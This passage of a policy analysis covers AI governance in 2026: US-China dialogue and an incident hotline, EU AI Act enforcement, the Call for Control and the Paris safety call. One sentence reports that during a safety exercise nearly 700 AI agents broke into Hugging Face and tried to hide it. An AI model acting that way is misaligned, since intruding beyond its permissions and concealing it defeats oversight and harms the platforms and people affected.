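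The plan also encourages open-source AI and help for poorer countries that want to build computing infrastructure. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Such an organisation would spread technology and coordinate rules, a very different role from that of the inspectorate Scher and colleagues have in mind. At the July 2026 conference, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly developing ones, according to Asia Times (2026). These countries could support China when governments negotiate standards, and some would have reason to resist a treaty that limited their access to Chinese models.

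China still objects to American chip controls, and its foreign and commerce ministries opposed the November 2026 rule on remote access. When reporters asked about the San Francisco Declaration, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said China opposed closed, exclusive groupings.

### What happened in Geneva in 2024

Export controls on chips dominated the first official talks between the United States and China on AI risks, according to American officials. President Biden and President Xi agreed to hold the talks when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, and the talks took place in Geneva the following May. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese side dismissed its worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls.

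Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". He thought that China was focused on using AI throughout its economy and did not expect to build systems that could escape human control. But Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubted that China was uninterested in the most advanced AI or unaware of its risks. He thought that it had fallen behind because it lacked computing power. American officials believe that in other negotiations China has presented itself as the weaker side and won concessions that Washington later regretted.

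Sullivan and Remler both served in the Biden administration, so this is one side's account. But China's public statement after the meeting also complained about American restrictions, which supports the account's main point. The talks did lead to an agreement between Biden and Xi, in Peru that November, that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

China has since put more emphasis on the danger of losing control of AI, which its regulators listed among the risks in a safety framework published in September 2025. In 2026 the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both the American and Chinese governments. That alarm is a better basis for negotiation than the abstract warnings of 2024, because China can worry about attacks on its banks and hospitals without accepting American predictions about superintelligence.

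### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and the two presidents agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. But just before the visit, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI.

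On 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes him as wanting "a shared vision of common goals and common threats". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the negotiators kept chip controls out of the discussion. This avoided the argument that had derailed the Geneva talks, but a treaty covering hardware would have to return to it.

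Trump and Xi accepted the proposal in Washington a few days later. Each government then published its own version, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The texts are otherwise nearly identical. The two sides would discuss the risks and benefits of AI, meet again by November and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Neither text mentions common standards, inspections or limits on development.

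*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that the announcement left unclear which incidents would count and what each side would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested to VOA that one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. This had already happened in the United States in July 2026, when, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide what they had done.

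Triolo thinks both governments would first have to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling the other country and assign technical staff to handle the reports. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The distinction matters because a government that detects a cyberattack needs to know quickly whether anyone ordered it. A hotline would help only if the other government knew whether anyone had ordered the attack and the caller believed its answer.

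The hotline was still not working by mid-November. On 10 November Bessent said that he also expected the two countries to share ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing methods would help prepare for common standards, since each country would at least know what the other meant by a test, but it would not oblige either country to test its models.

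Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should work together against AI safety risks and make sure AI always remained under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The meeting lasted about an hour and did not settle the disputes over chips.

In a television appearance the next day, Bessent announced a further agreement. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him saying both that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that "no major military operation" should start without a person involved. The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second might not. VOA reports that no written statement after the talks included the agreement, so outsiders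 can't tell which version the presidents meant or whether Xi would describe it the same way.

Even a written version would be hard to verify, because an officer could formally approve an attack planned by a machine with too little time to examine the plan. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments clearly defined which decisions humans must make. The 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons covered much less, but the White House put it in writing.

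Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, told a panel after the September summit that its limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could support. He said China is close enough to the United States to think it can catch up, so both countries would give up a lot by promising restraint.

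### European law

The European Union has gone furthest in making safety standards for frontier models enforceable. Developers of general-purpose models have had legal duties under the AI Act since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model with the help of independent experts and, if necessary, require access to the source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can order the developer to reduce the risk or take the model off the market.

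These are much the same powers that a national regulator would need under the scheme Trager and colleagues proposed. A treaty could therefore use the Commission as Europe's regulator. But the Commission can examine only models that fall under European law, and the AI Act gives it no control over where chips go. Member states issue their own export licences, so the Dutch government decides whether ASML can export its machines.

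Europe has also produced a binding treaty on AI, though it is mainly about human rights. The Council of Europe, a 46-country organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The EU, Britain and the United States signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in 2025. Countries that join the treaty must make sure AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also assess risks and give people a way to complain.

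The convention's exemptions would leave out much of what an AI safety treaty is meant to control. The convention does not apply to national defence, and members need not apply it to work that protects national security. It also generally excludes research and development on systems not yet in use, unless testing could harm people's rights. A developer training a dangerous model in secret could easily be exempt on one of these grounds. Each government can choose whether to apply the convention's rules directly to private companies or deal with the risks in another way.

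Countries that join the convention report to one another on what they have done, but no international inspectors check the reports. The convention comes into force after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, and signing alone doesn't bind a country to its main duties. The Biden administration signed for the United States, but ratification under Trump looks very unlikely.

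### The Call for Control

In September 2026 Finland and Norway sought support for something closer to a safety treaty. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched with Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, makes three requests. Companies should accept mandatory tests before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and call states together when AI passes certain levels of ability.

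The third request is the most important because it combines standards with a way of checking them, but it is cautiously worded. The signatories agreed to explore creating an institution, and did not say whether it would send inspectors, what it would inspect or what would happen if a country refused. The text doesn't mention chips or model weights. Leaving them out probably made it easier to sign, but an institution could not verify much without knowing where the chips are.

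Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch, representing the European Commission and 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Neither Britain nor France was on that list, though early reports differed on whether France had signed. Nine more countries joined soon afterwards, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*, bringing the total to about 30. The United States and China have not joined.

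Cotidianul's *Inteligența Artificială, o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate* reports that leaders from 31 countries met online on 28 October to discuss the next steps. Experts from interested countries will study possible international mechanisms. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested a pilot scheme for sharing reports of AI incidents, including near misses, as airlines already do. The signatories could start such a scheme without the United States or China, although most serious incidents would probably happen in American or Chinese companies.

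The signatories have some leverage over hardware, through Dutch lithography machines and the data centres in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. But Australia, Singapore and the Emirates also signed the San Francisco Declaration and depend on American technology, so they might hesitate to join a treaty that the United States opposed.

### Britain, France and Germany

Britain has moved closer to the United States since 2023. That year it hosted the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park, where the United States, China and the EU all signed a declaration warning of possible catastrophic harm. In February 2025 Britain and the United States both refused to sign the Paris declaration. Britain said the text lacked practical detail on global governance and didn't deal properly with national security.

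British ministers now seem to prefer technical cooperation to a single set of rules. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, from November 2026, Britain and Norway agreed to share testing methods and to make international governance "more complementary and interoperable". Countries with interoperable rules keep their own laws but make them compatible, for example by accepting one another's test results. This approach suits Britain, whose main strength is its AI Security Institute, but it would not settle what to do about a country that has no rules.

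France and Germany have struggled to balance safety with their hope of building an AI industry. In the November 2023 negotiations on the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy argued that developers of general-purpose models should follow codes of conduct instead of strict legal duties. France wanted to protect Mistral, a Paris start-up that competes with the American developers. Two years later, France and Germany jointly asked for a one-year delay to the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI.

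Germany and France have both since supported international action. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, signed the Call for Control at its launch. In November 2026 France led a separate "Paris call for AI safety and security", which governments and companies signed. The governments include Canada, Bahrain, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands, and Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also lists Japan. Ten developers joined, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, but Google and Meta did not, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. These reports do not list Britain or Germany among the governments that signed.

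The companies that signed agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warning of danger and shut down systems that go badly wrong. The signatories also plan a public collection of risk assessments in a standard format, so that outsiders can compare models. The collection could be valuable even if nobody enforced the other promises, because each company now describes risks in its own way. But the declaration isn't binding, and each company would decide when to shut down its own systems. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to the text but that such promises had failed before because no regulator followed them up.

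### The UN, scientists and developers

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 experts summarise the evidence without recommending policies, and their mandate excludes military AI. The United States voted against appointing them. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that the panel warned in September 2026 that current safeguards were "unravelling". The secretary-general, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing" of AI in his farewell address. The panel could help governments agree about the danger, as the UN's climate panel has done for global warming, but it has no power to inspect a developer or demand its data.

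In October 2025 many scientists, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. A month earlier, another appeal had asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on enforceable limits that no developer may cross. Governments will almost certainly miss that deadline because the United States opposes global rules.

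The developers have asked for less. In September 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face told the UN Security Council that countries should cooperate, agree on common standards for testing models and disclose more about incidents. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, replied that the companies had already lost control of their products. He wants governments to require licences, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, halt work on AI that improves itself and keep companies that fail basic safety requirements out of their markets.

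Two months later Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine humans keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they were. He called on researchers to leave the "default path", although his company had not signed the Paris call. Executives may sincerely fear the technology and still hope that any rules will suit their business. Their support for common tests weakens one argument against a treaty, because governments can no longer assume that the leading American companies would all oppose it.

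### Where the positions overlap

All three powers say humans should stay in control of AI, and all three support some exchange of information about incidents and testing. An agreement limited to those subjects looks achievable. China and Europe also support international standards in principle, but they want different laws, and only Europe has backed a body that would enable verification.

Chips are the most obvious thing to trade. The United States could let China buy more of them if Chinese data centres reported where the chips were and let inspectors count them. China's reluctance to buy the H200 suggests it might refuse. But Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind", and if he is right, Beijing still has a reason to bargain.

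For such a deal to work, American leaders would have to believe that the safety they gained from inspections outweighed the strength China gained from the chips. Chinese leaders would want assurance that the chips would keep coming even if the American government changed its mind. Both would also have to accept checks on their own projects, which neither has offered to do. The last row of the table is an inference from these positions, not a description of official terms.

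| Subject | United States | China | EU and supporters of the Call for Control | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Agreed to a channel with China | Agreed to a channel with the United States | Want shared reports of serious incidents | Strong, but the US-China channel has no public threshold |
| Testing | Voluntary audits; would exchange methods | Supports shared testing methods | EU requires tests for the riskiest models; the Call wants mandatory tests | Exchange of methods |
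| Common standards | Rejects global regulation | Supports them, mainly through the UN | Want governments to coordinate standards | China and Europe, in principle |
| Verification | Wants to check where exported chips are | Has not proposed inspectors | Want to explore an institution that enables it | Very little |
| Chips | Restricts exports and remote access | Wants the restrictions lifted | The Call does not mention them; EU countries license their own exports | Almost none |
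| Models and know-how | Wants to stop theft and distillation | Supports open-source AI | EU requires security for the riskiest models | Little |
| Military AI | Reports an understanding on human control | Xi supports human control of AI in general | The Council of Europe convention excludes defence | Human control, without agreed wording |
| Likely price of a treaty | Proof that China complies, and protection for its lead | Reliable access to chips, and equal status | Access to leading models and a say in the standards | Depends on checks that apply to everyone |
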